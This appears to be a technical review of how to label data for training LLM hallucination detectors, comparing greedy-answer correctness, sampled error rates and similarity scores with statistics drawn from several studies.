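Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers. With ten answers, a label of 0.6 is compatible with a wide range of risks, so small differences between two questions' labels mean little. Lugoloobi and colleagues note that low-variance estimates require several answers per question, which takes a lot of compute. They drew 50 answers for their smaller models, which keeps the standard error below about 0.07, but only 5 for a larger one, where it can reach 0.22.

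Small samples are especially likely to miss rare errors. If p = 0.1, the chance that n answers contain no error is 0.9ⁿ, which is 73% for three answers, 59% for five, 35% for ten and about 0.003% for 100. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looks for such missed errors by drawing five responses to each prompt and using features of the prompts to predict which ones would produce failures if sampled more times.

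A researcher who doesn't know p has to use the observed error rate in the standard-error formula, which fails when all the answers agree. If all ten answers are right, the formula gives a standard error of 0, as if the risk were known to be zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals based on this formula in simulations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 right-or-wrong results. Even with 100 results, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

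Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which has a nonzero width even when all the results agree, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every value of p as equally likely. For no errors in ten answers, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.28, and the Bayesian one is nearly the same. Their simulations concern a model's accuracy over several questions, but the same calculation applies to several answers to one question.

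These intervals matter when someone reads the label of a single question. In training, the errors in the labels largely cancel across questions. Among many questions with p = 0.1 and ten answers each, about 35% receive the label 0, 39% receive 0.1 and 26% receive 0.2 or more. The average label is 0.1.

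## How often do the greedy answer and the sampled answers disagree?

An early measurement comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), which studied fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. Before training Google's PaLM 2-S on new facts, the team needed to know which facts it could already recall. The model is now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the study's scheme for sorting facts.

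For each factual question, they built ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen example questions and answers. With each prompt, the model gave one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5, for a total of 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question. An answer had to match the gold answer exactly to count as correct. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
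|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Right with all ten prompts | Any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Right with some prompts | Any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Right at least once | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The greedy answers vary in this study because the prompts contain different examples. Asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the model gave the correct answer, "Punta Gorda", with some sets of examples and "Belmopan" with others. A researcher who used only one prompt would see one of these answers and not know that other examples would have changed it. For the 23% of questions in the MaybeKnown category, the greedy correctness label therefore depends on which examples the prompt contains.

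For the 17% in the WeaklyKnown category, the greedy label is 1 with every prompt, although the model sometimes gives the right answer when sampled. The category doesn't show how far the label is from the hallucination risk, because one right answer in 160 is enough to qualify. A model that is wrong 99% of the time would still give at least one right answer in about 80% of cases, so many of these greedy labels may be nearly correct.

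Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues applied the scheme to Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They found that training on Unknown facts lowered accuracy on other, previously HighlyKnown facts by about 15 percentage points. To get clear cases, they kept only the HighlyKnown and Unknown questions. That suits a study of forgetting, but a hallucination detector also has to handle the questions this leaves out. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, the same filter would remove 40% of the questions, including all those on which the greedy answer is right with some prompts and wrong with others.

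### Average scores under greedy decoding and sampling

In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested seven models, changing only the decoding. They compared greedy decoding with 16 to 128 sampled answers per question at temperature 1. The table shows accuracy or benchmark score for three of the models on four benchmarks with definite right answers, listing the greedy result first and then the sampled average.

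| Benchmark | Samples per question | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixEval (mostly short answers) | 16 | 74.6 / 72.5 | 76.2 / 76.2 | 89.2 / 88.8 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 32 | 47.8 / 50.7 | 64.4 / 61.7 | 82.6 / 82.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 128 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 83.5 / 72.0 | 84.5 / 83.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 128 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 67.7 / 48.2 | 89.6 / 84.1 |

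Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling in 25 of the 28 combinations of seven models and four benchmarks. The gaps were largest in programming, where one wrong token can break a program, and smallest on MixEval, where they never exceeded 2.1 points. Of the four benchmarks, MixEval is the closest to the short-answer questions that researchers use to train hallucination detectors.

In terms of labels, Qwen2-7B's greedy correctness labels on GSM8K average 0.165, while its error rate averages 0.28.

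Zhang and colleagues, who sampled at temperature 0.7, found smaller gaps than Song and colleagues did. They tested four models on four benchmarks. Greedy decoding scored higher in 11 of the 16 combinations and lower in four, with one tie. The largest gap was 4.2 points. All four cases where sampling scored higher were on MuSR, the reasoning benchmark. The lower temperature may explain the smaller gaps, but the models also differ between the two studies.

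A single random run cannot safely replace either method. Song and colleagues found that the best and worst of 128 runs on GSM8K differed by 13.4 points for Llama-3-8B, but on MixEval the difference was at most 1.5 points for any model. Zhang and colleagues report a difference of 18.6 points on GSM8K for Llama 3.1 8B.

Chance in the individual answers can't fully explain the largest of these differences, so something that affected whole runs at once must have added to the instability. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so if the answers were drawn independently, the score of a single Llama-3-8B run would have a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points. Song and colleagues measured 2.5 points. Independent draws would also normally put the best and worst of Zhang and colleagues' 50 runs no more than about 4 points apart, and the gap they reported was larger.

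### Disagreement on individual questions

Greedy and sampled answers can disagree on many individual questions even when their average scores are close. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen 2.5 7B scored 53.3% with greedy decoding and 53.0% with sampling on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. From their published standard errors, we can calculate a minimum for how much the greedy and sampled answers disagreed.

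Suppose a share e of the sampled answers to a question are wrong. The verdict on the greedy answer then differs from the verdicts on a share e of the sampled answers if the greedy answer is right, and on a share 1 − e if it is wrong. Both shares are at least e(1 − e), so the average disagreement over all questions is at least the average of e(1 − e).

The standard error of the sampled average was 0.36 points, with 12,187 questions and 50 answers to each. Putting these numbers into Zhang and colleagues' variance formula gives

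0.0036² × 12,187 = (0.249 − σ²)/50 + σ²

where 0.249 is μ(1 − μ) for an average accuracy μ of 0.530. The solution is σ² ≈ 0.156, and the average of e(1 − e) is 0.249 − 0.156, or about 0.09. The greedy verdict therefore differs from at least 9% of the sampled verdicts, although the two averages are only 0.3 points apart. This is also the smallest possible average distance between the greedy correctness label and the error rate. The same calculation for the model's other results gives:

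| Benchmark (Qwen 2.5 7B) | Greedy | Sampled | Gap in averages | Disagreement, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.2% | 90.2% | 0.0 points | 3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 53.3% | 53.0% | 0.3 points | 9% |
| MuSR | 49.2% | 50.9% | 1.7 points | 18% |

The pattern fits the question-level success rates that Zhang and colleagues report. Most GSM8K questions have a success rate near 0 or 1, but many questions on the harder benchmarks fall in between, and a label of 0 or 1 summarises those poorly.

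On a single question, the greedy answer can be right while most sampled answers are wrong. Song and colleagues describe a GSM8K problem about a boy who pays $60 for ten karate classes. His parents will not sign him up again if he pays more than $10 for each class he attends, and the problem asks how many classes he can miss. The answer is 4, because he has to attend six classes to keep the price at $10 each. Qwen2-7B's greedy answer was 4, but 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong. The greedy label is therefore 0, meaning correct, while the error rate is 0.89. This gives the greedy label a bias of about −0.89, which Miftakhova and Zaytsev call the "mode-mean gap".

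Even the greedy answer reached the right number only by luck, because the reasoning was wrong. The model calculated that each class cost $6 and then subtracted 6 from 10. A correctness check that uses only the final number can't detect this error.

For short factual answers, the share of samples that match the greedy answer limits how far the greedy label can be from the samples' error rate. If eight of ten samples have the same meaning as the greedy answer, those eight are right or wrong along with it. At most two samples can then have a different verdict, so the greedy label is at most 0.2 from the ten-sample error rate.

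In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They drew ten samples per question at temperature 0.7 and counted how many matched the greedy answer in meaning. As a detector of wrong greedy answers, this count had an average AUROC of 79.3%, so right greedy answers (label 0) usually had more matching samples than wrong ones (label 1). When a wrong greedy answer has few matching samples, the other samples may include right answers or may be wrong in different ways, and agreement alone can't distinguish these cases.

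### Greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable

The same model can give different greedy answers to the same prompt depending on the hardware, the software and even the other requests that a server is handling, although in theory the answer should always be the same.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example, in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process several requests together in a batch to save time, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't see or control. If the two most probable tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and everything the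 model writes afterwards may change.

Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, measured how often this happens. They ran Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on 150 mathematics and science questions, with one request at a time and one token per step, and stopped each answer at 128 tokens. They then changed how the software ran the model:

- Checking several guessed tokens in one step, a common way to speed up generation, changed 60% of the outputs.
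- Padding the prompts to a standard length changed 68%.
- Processing four prompts together changed 69%.

Repeating the original procedure on 60 of the questions reproduced all 60 outputs exactly. The changes therefore came from the way the software ran the model, not from random variation between runs. Each changed output first diverged at a near-tie, where the leading token was at most about 1.45 times as probable as the runner-up.

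Other tests show similar effects. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the software routine that computes the model's attention layers, and 39% to 55% of the outputs changed. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the accuracy of a DeepSeek model that writes long chains of reasoning had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the combinations. The standard deviation was 1.71 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed almost all of this variation, so a researcher who needs repeatable greedy labels can use higher precision, which takes more memory or computing time.

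Short answers should change less often because they contain fewer tokens at which a near-tie can occur. In Khan and Kumar R's test of guessed tokens, 32% of the outputs had changed by token 64 and 60% by token 128. If a first change were equally likely at every token, the 32% figure would imply a chance of about 3% for a five-token answer. This estimate is rough because the chance depends on how close the leading tokens are in probability.

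A change in a short answer is more likely to matter than a change in a long explanation, where most changes affect only the wording. Khan and Kumar R could compare the chosen option in 192 changed outputs to multiple-choice questions, and it differed in only two. A short answer has little wording to vary, and its first token often decides which name or place the model gives. Gabriel and Wang found that the spread of probabilities at this first token predicts errors at least as well as agreement among ten samples, which suggests that much of the model's uncertainty is already present there.

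In the Australian question, Sydney, at 0.45, is only 1.125 times as probable as Canberra, at 0.40, which is well within the range where Khan and Kumar R saw outputs change. On another machine, the greedy answer could be Canberra, and the greedy correctness label would switch from 1 to 0. The hallucination risk would stay at about 0.60, because rounding barely changes the probabilities. Averaging greedy labels from many machines would measure how often Sydney comes out ahead, not the hallucination risk.

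### What if the deployed model samples?

Many developers now recommend or require sampling, especially for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, Google strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance on complex mathematics and reasoning. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has raised its default temperature from 0 for its moonshot-v1 models to 0.6 for its Kimi K2 models and 1.0 for its K2 reasoning models, according to its documentation. Users can't change the temperature for Kimi K2.6.

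Some services accept a temperature setting but ignore it. According to the software developer Schmalbach, Google's migration guide confirms this for two Gemini models. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behaviour for a Claude model accessed through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers. A researcher who sets the temperature to 0 to get a greedy answer from these models gets an ordinary sampled answer and no warning. The resulting label describes one random sample, even if the researcher records it as a greedy label.

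An error message is safer, because the researcher learns that greedy decoding is unavailable. The restrictions don't cover every model. A post in the OpenAI forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* lists GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature setting when its reasoning is switched off.

If the deployed model samples its answers, a greedy label describes an answer that users may rarely see. It would mark the karate problem as safe, although nearly nine in ten users would get a wrong answer. For a reasoning model that tends to loop at low temperatures, the label could instead record failures that users would seldom see.

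The error rate avoids both problems if the samples come from the deployed system. The researcher doesn't need to know the temperature, because the samples reflect whatever settings the provider uses. The estimate holds only while the provider keeps the model and settings the same.

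## Which label trains the better detector?

In Miftakhova and Zaytsev's experiments, probes trained on the error rate had an AUROC 17 to 18 points higher than probes trained on the semantic dissimilarity of the greedy answer. Most of that gap comes from replacing similarity with a correctness check. Drawing ten answers instead of one accounts for only 2 or 3 points.

### How the probes worked

Miftakhova and Zaytsev used questions from SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Every prompt contained a passage, so the models mostly had to find the answer in the text instead of recalling it. They used 8,456 training questions and 1,057 test questions from SQuAD, and 6,000 training questions and 1,500 test questions from each of the other two datasets.

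They trained a separate probe for each model and dataset. The probe reads one layer's activations at every token of the prompt. Because some tokens say more about the risk than others, the probe learns a vector q that sets the weight of each token:

αⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ)

Here hⱼ is the activation vector at token j. A logistic regression then turns the weighted average of the activations into a risk between 0 and 1. This design is called an attention probe. The simpler linear probe gives every token the same weight.

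The table gives AUROCs for attention probes in the main experiments, where both labels use the same correctness check. In each pair, the first AUROC is for the greedy correctness label and the second is for the ten-answer error rate.

| Model | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.4% / 69.2% | 62.8% / 66.3% | 54.4% / 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.0% / 80.2% | 69.0% / 71.2% | 58.1% / 58.8% |
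| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2% / 85.7% | 79.0% / 81.5% | 74.8% / 74.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 73.9% / 77.0% | 72.9% / 74.1% | 60.1% / 65.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 73.2% / 78.0% | 70.2% / 71.6% | 63.3% / 63.3% |
| Average | 74.9% / 78.0% | 70.8% / 72.9% | 62.2% / 65.0% |

Detectors trained on the error rate did better in 13 of the 15 comparisons and tied in the other two. The average gain was 3.1 points on SQuAD, 2.2 on Natural Questions and 2.8 on HotpotQA.

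Probe design made a bigger difference than the number of answers. With greedy correctness labels, attention probes beat linear probes by an average of 12.0 points on SQuAD, 9.4 on Natural Questions and 4.4 on HotpotQA. Some of this gap may come from the choice of layer, because the linear probes read only the last layer and the middle layers often carried more information.

### Comparing six labels

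An appendix compares the error rate with five alternatives, all used to train attention probes. The AUROCs are averages across models.

| Training label | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 79.45% | 74.13% |
| Error rate, weighted by answer probability | 77.77% | 74.02% |
| Relative probability mass of wrong and right answers | 66.16% | 73.75% |
| Semantic dissimilarity of the greedy answer | 62.03% | 55.93% |
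| Mean semantic dissimilarity | 54.68% | 58.24% |
| Semantic dissimilarity, weighted by answer probability | 59.31% | 58.90% |

The first three labels all use the correctness check, and on both datasets the worst of them beat the best of the similarity labels. Weighting the error rate by probability did little harm here, although it can badly distort the label on a single question. The relative probability mass almost matched the error rate on Natural Questions but fell 13 points short on SQuAD. This label relies on a substitute value when the ten answers to a question are all right or all wrong, which may have happened more often on SQuAD and caused the gap.

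These results and the averages from the main experiments fill in all four cells of the grid. Each cell gives the AUROC on SQuAD, then on Natural Questions.

| | Scored by similarity to the gold answer | Scored by a correctness check |
|---|---|---|
| **One greedy answer** | 62.0% / 55.9% | 74.9% / 70.8% |
| **Ten sampled answers** | 54.7% / 58.2% | 78.0% / 72.9% |

For the greedy answer, switching from similarity to a correctness check raises the AUROC by about 13 points on SQuAD and 15 on Natural Questions. For ten sampled answers, the same switch raises it by about 23 points on SQuAD and 15 on Natural Questions.

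Sampling more answers matters much less than replacing the similarity score with a correctness check. With the correctness check, going from one greedy answer to ten sampled ones adds about 3 points on SQuAD and 2 on Natural Questions. With similarity, the same change adds about 2 points on Natural Questions but lowers the score on SQuAD by about 7. A researcher who can make only one improvement to the greedy dissimilarity label should switch to the correctness check and keep the single answer.

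The comparison within the right-hand column changes both the decoding method, from greedy to sampling at temperature 1, and the number of answers, from one to ten. Training a probe on the verdict for one randomly sampled answer would separate the two effects. If that probe did as well as the one trained on ten answers, the gain would come from removing the greedy label's bias, but if it did no better than the one trained on the greedy label, the gain would come from averaging.

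### Why might similarity train worse probes?

Miftakhova and Zaytsev attribute the result to the mismatch between similarity and correctness, but their experiments do not show how the mismatch affects training. The explanations below are hypotheses.

The probe may learn what kind of answer a question calls for instead of how likely the model is to get it wrong. Suppose half of the questions ask for a year and half ask for a person. The model is wrong on 60% of the year questions and 30% of the person questions. Right answers have a dissimilarity of 0, wrong years 0.10 and wrong people 0.50. The average dissimilarity is then 0.06 for year questions and 0.15 for person questions, even though the model is wrong more often on year questions.

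A probe that can detect only the type of question would learn from these labels that questions about people are riskier. Its AUROC against correct verdicts would be 35%, worse than chance, compared with 65% if it were trained on error rates. Real probes can detect more than the type of question, but the type is probably simple to detect from the prompt, so it could easily dominate what they learn.

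The labels may also vary too little. If most dissimilarities lie between 0.1 and 0.4, a probe that outputs 0.25 for every question already has close to the lowest possible loss. Learning the remaining differences would reduce the loss only slightly, and some of those differences reflect only wording.

Neither explanation accounts for why extra samples hurt the similarity label on SQuAD, where the gold answers are phrases copied from the passage. A greedy answer may copy the same phrase and have a dissimilarity of 0, while some of the sampled answers say the same thing in other words. Averaging would then add differences in wording that the greedy label doesn't have. The result for the probability-weighted label, which gives more weight to the most probable answers, fits this idea on SQuAD, where its AUROC falls between those of the other two similarity labels. On Natural Questions, however,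 its AUROC is slightly higher than both.

### How reliable are the numbers?

The average error rates in the six-label comparison don't match those in the main experiments. On SQuAD, the average is 79.45% in the comparison and 78.01% in the main experiments. On Natural Questions, the averages are 74.13% and 72.94%, respectively.

The comparison must include another model or different training runs, because no subset of the five models' SQuAD results averages 79.45%. The Natural Questions figure is identical to the main result for Llama-2-7B alone, but that model's SQuAD result is 77.01%. The mismatch of 1 to 1.5 points is small next to the gap of 13 points or more between the columns of the grid, but it is about half as large as the gain from sampling. That gain is safer to read from the main results alone, which show both labels side by side.

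Two pairs of HotpotQA results are also suspicious. For both labels, the AUROC was 74.84% with Qwen3.5-9B and 63.29% with Gemma-4-E2B. The labels also tied for three of the five models when the probes read the finished answer instead of the prompt. Two probes trained on different labels would very rarely agree so closely on 1,500 questions, so the same result may have been entered twice. Without the two ties in the main experiments, the average gain rises from 2.7 to 3.1 points, so they don't explain the error rate's advantage.

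The comparison of six labels has no error bars. By a standard approximation, the sampling error of one AUROC is about 1.5 points on the SQuAD test set and 1.3 on the Natural Questions test set if half of the answers are wrong, and higher if the split is uneven. The smallest gains in the main results, such as 0.5 points for Qwen3.5-9B on SQuAD, could therefore be chance. The consistent direction of the gains across models is better evidence, and Miftakhova and Zaytsev report that the difference in average rank between the two labels is statistically significant. Differences of 13 points or more are much larger than the sampling error, though scores could vary more between training runs than between samples of test questions.

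They also varied the number of sampled answers behind the error rate, using HotpotQA and two models:

| Sampled answers per question | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57.47% | 52.47% |
| 5 | 58.17% | 53.82% |
| 10 | 59.07% | 58.26% |

The probes for both models improved with more answers, as theory predicts, but the gain for Llama-2-7B was only 1.6 points, about the size of the sampling error. The probes for Qwen2.5-7B were barely above chance with three or five answers.

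With three or five samples, both models also did worse than their probes trained on greedy correctness labels in the main experiments, which had AUROCs of 60.13% and 58.10%. But the two sets of runs can't be safely compared, because the ten-sample result for Llama-2-7B is 59.07% here and 65.48% in the main experiments, with the same label and dataset. Something else must differ between the runs, so these results don't establish that one greedy answer makes a better label than five sampled ones. The ablation supports using ten answers over three, but it doesn't establish how few are enough to beat the greedy label.

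### Does the test favour one of the labels?

Computing an AUROC requires test cases marked right or wrong, and a probe can score higher if its training labels resemble those marks. Miftakhova and Zaytsev describe the test only as "binary error classification". This most likely means that they mark each test question by whether the greedy answer failed their correctness check, since they use greedy answers for the binary training labels and for the entropy baseline.

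If so, the test favours the greedy correctness label, because those probes were trained on what the test measures. Probes trained on the error rate still scored 2 to 3 points higher, which makes the gain more impressive. If the test marks came from the error rate instead, for example by counting a question as wrong when most samples failed, the test would favour the error rate and the small gain would mean much less.

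A label that differs from the test target can still train the better probe if it is less noisy. In Miller's true-or-false example, the variance across questions is 0.25 for greedy correctness labels and 0.10 for ten-sample error rates. A probe with thousands of inputs and a few thousand training questions can easily fit noise in its labels, and the error rates contain less of it.

Results for probes that read the finished answer fit this account. Those probes score one particular answer, so the label for that answer is the natural target. Switching to the error rate raised their average AUROC by only 1.4 points on SQuAD, 0.7 on Natural Questions and 1.1 on HotpotQA, and lowered it in three of the 15 comparisons.

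The similarity labels are at a disadvantage under either reading, because the test uses the same correctness check as the other labels. Suppose a model often answers one type of question by listing several names, including the right one. The check passes any answer that contains the gold answer, so a probe trained with it learns to rate these questions as safe, and the test counts that rating as correct. The extra names raise the dissimilarity, so a probe trained on similarity may rate the same questions as risky. The test would count that rating as an error even if a human reader rejected the lists.

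Random mistakes in the check can't explain the whole gap. If 90% of the "right" marks and 90% of the "wrong" marks were accurate, a probe with a true AUROC of 75% would still score 70%. The probes trained on greedy dissimilarity scored 62% and 56%. Systematic mistakes like the one above could explain more. Testing all six probes against human labels, or against a strong LLM judge, would show how much of the gap remains.

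### An exception on multiple-choice questions

The error rate was a much worse training label on MMLU-Pro, where the model picks one of ten options by outputting a single letter. For Qwen2.5-7B, the attention probe had an AUROC of 74.40% when trained on greedy correctness labels and 56.95% when trained on the error rate. A linear probe trained on greedy labels reached 69.23%. Miftakhova and Zaytsev conclude that soft targets offer no benefit when the answer is a single token.

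Another possibility is that the training failed. For Qwen2.5-3B, the attention probe trained on greedy labels had an AUROC of 50.00%, the value for a detector that gives every question the same score. A linear probe trained on the same labels reached 63.89%, so the labels contained usable information. If training failed completely here, it could have partly failed for other attention probes. For this smaller model, the attention probe trained on the error rate did better, at 53.55%, but that is still close to chance.

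The theory gives no reason to expect the error rate to be a poor label for one-token answers. Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to state its confidence on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, using the share of correct answers among repeated samples as the label. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 78.3%. Their method differs too much for a direct comparison, but their result shows that such labels can work in this format. Rerunning the MMLU-Pro experiment with several random seeds would help settle the question.

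### Is greedy success easier to predict?

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear probes to predict success on mathematics problems, labelled either by whether the greedy answer is right or by whether the most common of five sampled answers is right. The AUROCs are averages over MATH, GSM8K and the 30 competition problems of AIME 2025.

| Model | Greedy answer | Most common of five answers |
|---|---|---|
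| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 84% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% | 85% |

They suggest that greedy success is generally easier to predict because deterministic decoding removes noise from the target. The table shows this for only one of the three models, and most of that model's difference comes from AIME. The AUROCs for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, are 83.7% for the greedy answer and 83.8% for the most common one. They are 76.2% and 71.7% on GSM8K, and 91.1% and 71.2% on AIME.

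Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved two of the 30 AIME problems with greedy decoding and five with the most common answer. The greedy AUROC therefore depends on how the probe ranked the two solved problems against the 28 unsolved ones. The probe ranked 51 of the 56 pairs correctly, and ranking one solved problem differently could have changed the AUROC by many points. Yet AIME counts for a third of the average, as much as the 5,000 MATH problems.

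The gap between 68% and 85% for Qwen2.5-1.5B is also unreliable, for a similar reason. This model solved no AIME problems with greedy decoding, so the AUROC for greedy success is undefined on that test. Its most common answer was correct for one problem, and the probe's AUROC of 93.1% on AIME means the probe ranked that problem above 27 of the 29 others.

Each probe is tested against its own kind of label, so the table shows which label is easier to predict, not which one trains the better detector. A better test set would not change that. To find out which label trains the better detector, a researcher has to test both probes against the same set of labels, as Miftakhova and Zaytsev seem to have done.

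Whether the most common answer is correct is also a poor measure of the error rate. Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 90% of the time, and its wrong answers to each problem are always the same. The most common of five answers is then right in 68% of cases for the first problem and 99% for the second. Both problems usually get the label "success", although the model is four times as likely to answer the first one wrong.

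The label can also differ from the majority of verdicts. If two of five answers are right and the other three are wrong in three different ways, the right answer is the most common, so the label is "success" even though the error rate is 0.6.

### Noise in the measured success rate

Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict the success rate itself. They scored these probes by rank correlation, which is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. On a set of school competition problems, the correlation was 0.64 for both Qwen2.5-Math models. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, it was 0.58, 0.50 and 0.40 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that binary success is more predictable than the success rate, because the AUROCs for binary labels mostly exceed 70%.

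Rank correlation and AUROC have different scales, so a correlation of 0.58 is not a worse result than an AUROC of 70%. Doubling an AUROC and subtracting 1 gives a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect ranking. For GPT-OSS-20B on the same competition problems, the probes for success by the most common answer had AUROCs of 79.3%, 73.5% and 69.1% at the three effort levels. Rescaled, these are 0.59, 0.47 and 0.38, almost the same as the correlations for the success rate. The rescaled AUROC and the rank correlation are different statistics, but the figures give no sign that binary success is much easier to predict than the success rate.

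The correlations are also too low because the measured success rates are noisy. Even a probe that knew each problem's true success rate would not correlate perfectly with a rate from five runs. Under the simple statistical model that Wang found to fit question-level accuracies, the measured correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by

√(K / (K + 1))

where K is the number of runs. The factor is 0.91 for GPT-OSS-20B, with five runs per problem, and 0.99 for the Qwen models, with 50. The formula holds exactly for ordinary correlation and only approximately for rank correlation.

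Dividing 0.58 by 0.91 gives 0.64, so noise alone could explain the difference between GPT-OSS-20B at low effort and the Qwen models. Noise can't explain the decline from low to high effort, because all three levels used five runs.

### Other comparisons of hard and soft labels

Unlike a hard label, which is either 0 or 1, a soft label can take any value in between. In an appendix, Ji and colleagues tested soft labels made from a single response by training detectors to predict three automatic quality measures directly: ROUGE-L, the probability that an entailment model assigns to the response, and the score from QuestEval, a question-answering metric. They tried each measure in its original form, rescaled to the range of the training data, and converted to a rank.

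The prediction error was smallest for the original values and largest for the ranks. Ji and colleagues conclude that the precise order of the responses is harder to predict. But the size of the error also depends on how spread out the labels are. Ranks between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.29, so a detector that always predicts the average has a typical error of 0.29. If the original scores have a standard deviation of only 0.10, the same kind of detector has a typical error of 0.10. We therefore can't tell from the errors which form of the label is best.

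They also didn't test these detectors against the ones trained on their right-or-wrong labels. They assigned those labels only to responses on which all three measures agreed, so the main detector's 84% accuracy is for the clearer cases.

A more direct comparison comes from research on routing, which means choosing which of several models should answer a request. *Hybrid LLM* (Ding, Mallick and colleagues, 2024) trained a router to send easy requests to a small model and the rest to a large one. The hard label was 1 if a single sampled response from the small model scored at least as high on BARTScore as one from the large model. The soft label was how often this happened when ten responses were sampled from each model. A third label also used ten responses from each model, but counted the small model as good enough if its score was within a chosen margin of the large model's.

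The table shows how much quality fell when the router sent 40% of requests to the small model, compared with sending every request to the large one.

| Small model / large model | One response each | Ten responses each | Ten responses, with a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B / Llama-2-13B | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-13B / GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.5% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| FLAN-T5 (800M) / Llama-2-13B | 13.8% | 13.1% | 10.3% |

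Sampling ten responses worked slightly better than sampling one for all three pairs. Changing the definition of a good response helped more, especially for the third pair. Without the margin, about 90% of that pair's soft labels were 0, which left the router little to learn from. The models are old, but in the grid for hallucination labels, changing how an answer is scored also matters more than sampling more answers.

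The hard label in this experiment came from random samples instead of greedy answers, so its errors are random and largely cancel over the 10,000 training requests. This may be why nine more responses per model added so little.

*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows the difference between random and systematic labels more clearly, using items that several people had labelled and often disagreed about. It compares training on the full distribution of the annotators' labels, on hard labels drawn at random from that distribution, and on the majority vote. The first two methods did not differ significantly on any of four measures. Both had a calibration error (the typical gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) of 0.019, compared with 0.082 for the majority vote. When only a few annotators had labelled each item, training on the randomly drawn hard labels worked better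 than training on the full distribution.

In a hallucination dataset, judging one randomly sampled answer is like drawing one annotator's label at random. Judging the greedy answer is closer to taking the majority vote, because it systematically discards less likely outcomes. By this analogy, labels from a single sampled answer might train a better-calibrated detector than labels from a single greedy answer, with about the same effort. But disagreement among people may behave differently from variation in a model's answers, so the idea needs a direct test.

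### When a more accurate label trains a worse model

Xi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to state its confidence, using three labels in turn. The first was the share of 20 sampled answers that were correct. The second was a probe's estimate of the chance that the particular answer was right. The third was the average of the probe's estimates over all 20 answers. They trained on TriviaQA and tested on it and three other datasets of factual questions.

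| Training label | Calibration error, TriviaQA | Calibration error, other datasets | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 20 answers correct | 0.093 | 0.227 | 87.8% | 74.7% |
| Probe's estimate for one answer | 0.024 | 0.113 | 92.8% | 78.3% |
| Probe's average over 20 answers | 0.012 | 0.099 | 93.0% | 78.5% |

The share of correct answers, although the most accurate of these labels, produced the worst results in every column.

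To find out why, Xi and colleagues trained two hybrids. The first ranked the training questions by their share of correct answers but took its values from the probe's labels. Its calibration error on the other datasets was 0.233, no better than before. The second used the probe's ranking and took its values from the shares, and its error fell to 0.145. Most of the benefit therefore came from how the probe ranked the training questions.

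They suggest that the probe's label contains only information in the model's own activations, so the fine-tuned model can learn the pattern and apply it to new questions. The share of correct answers also varies for reasons that the activations don't encode, and the model can only memorise those differences one question at a time. In support of this, the fine-tuned models matched the training labels more closely when the labels followed the probe's order.

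These results don't favour similarity labels. The probe had learned from right-or-wrong verdicts on sampled answers to 10,000 training questions, so all three labels rely on a correctness check. The results also come from fine-tuning a whole model, whereas a small probe trained on fixed activations has less capacity to memorise individual questions.

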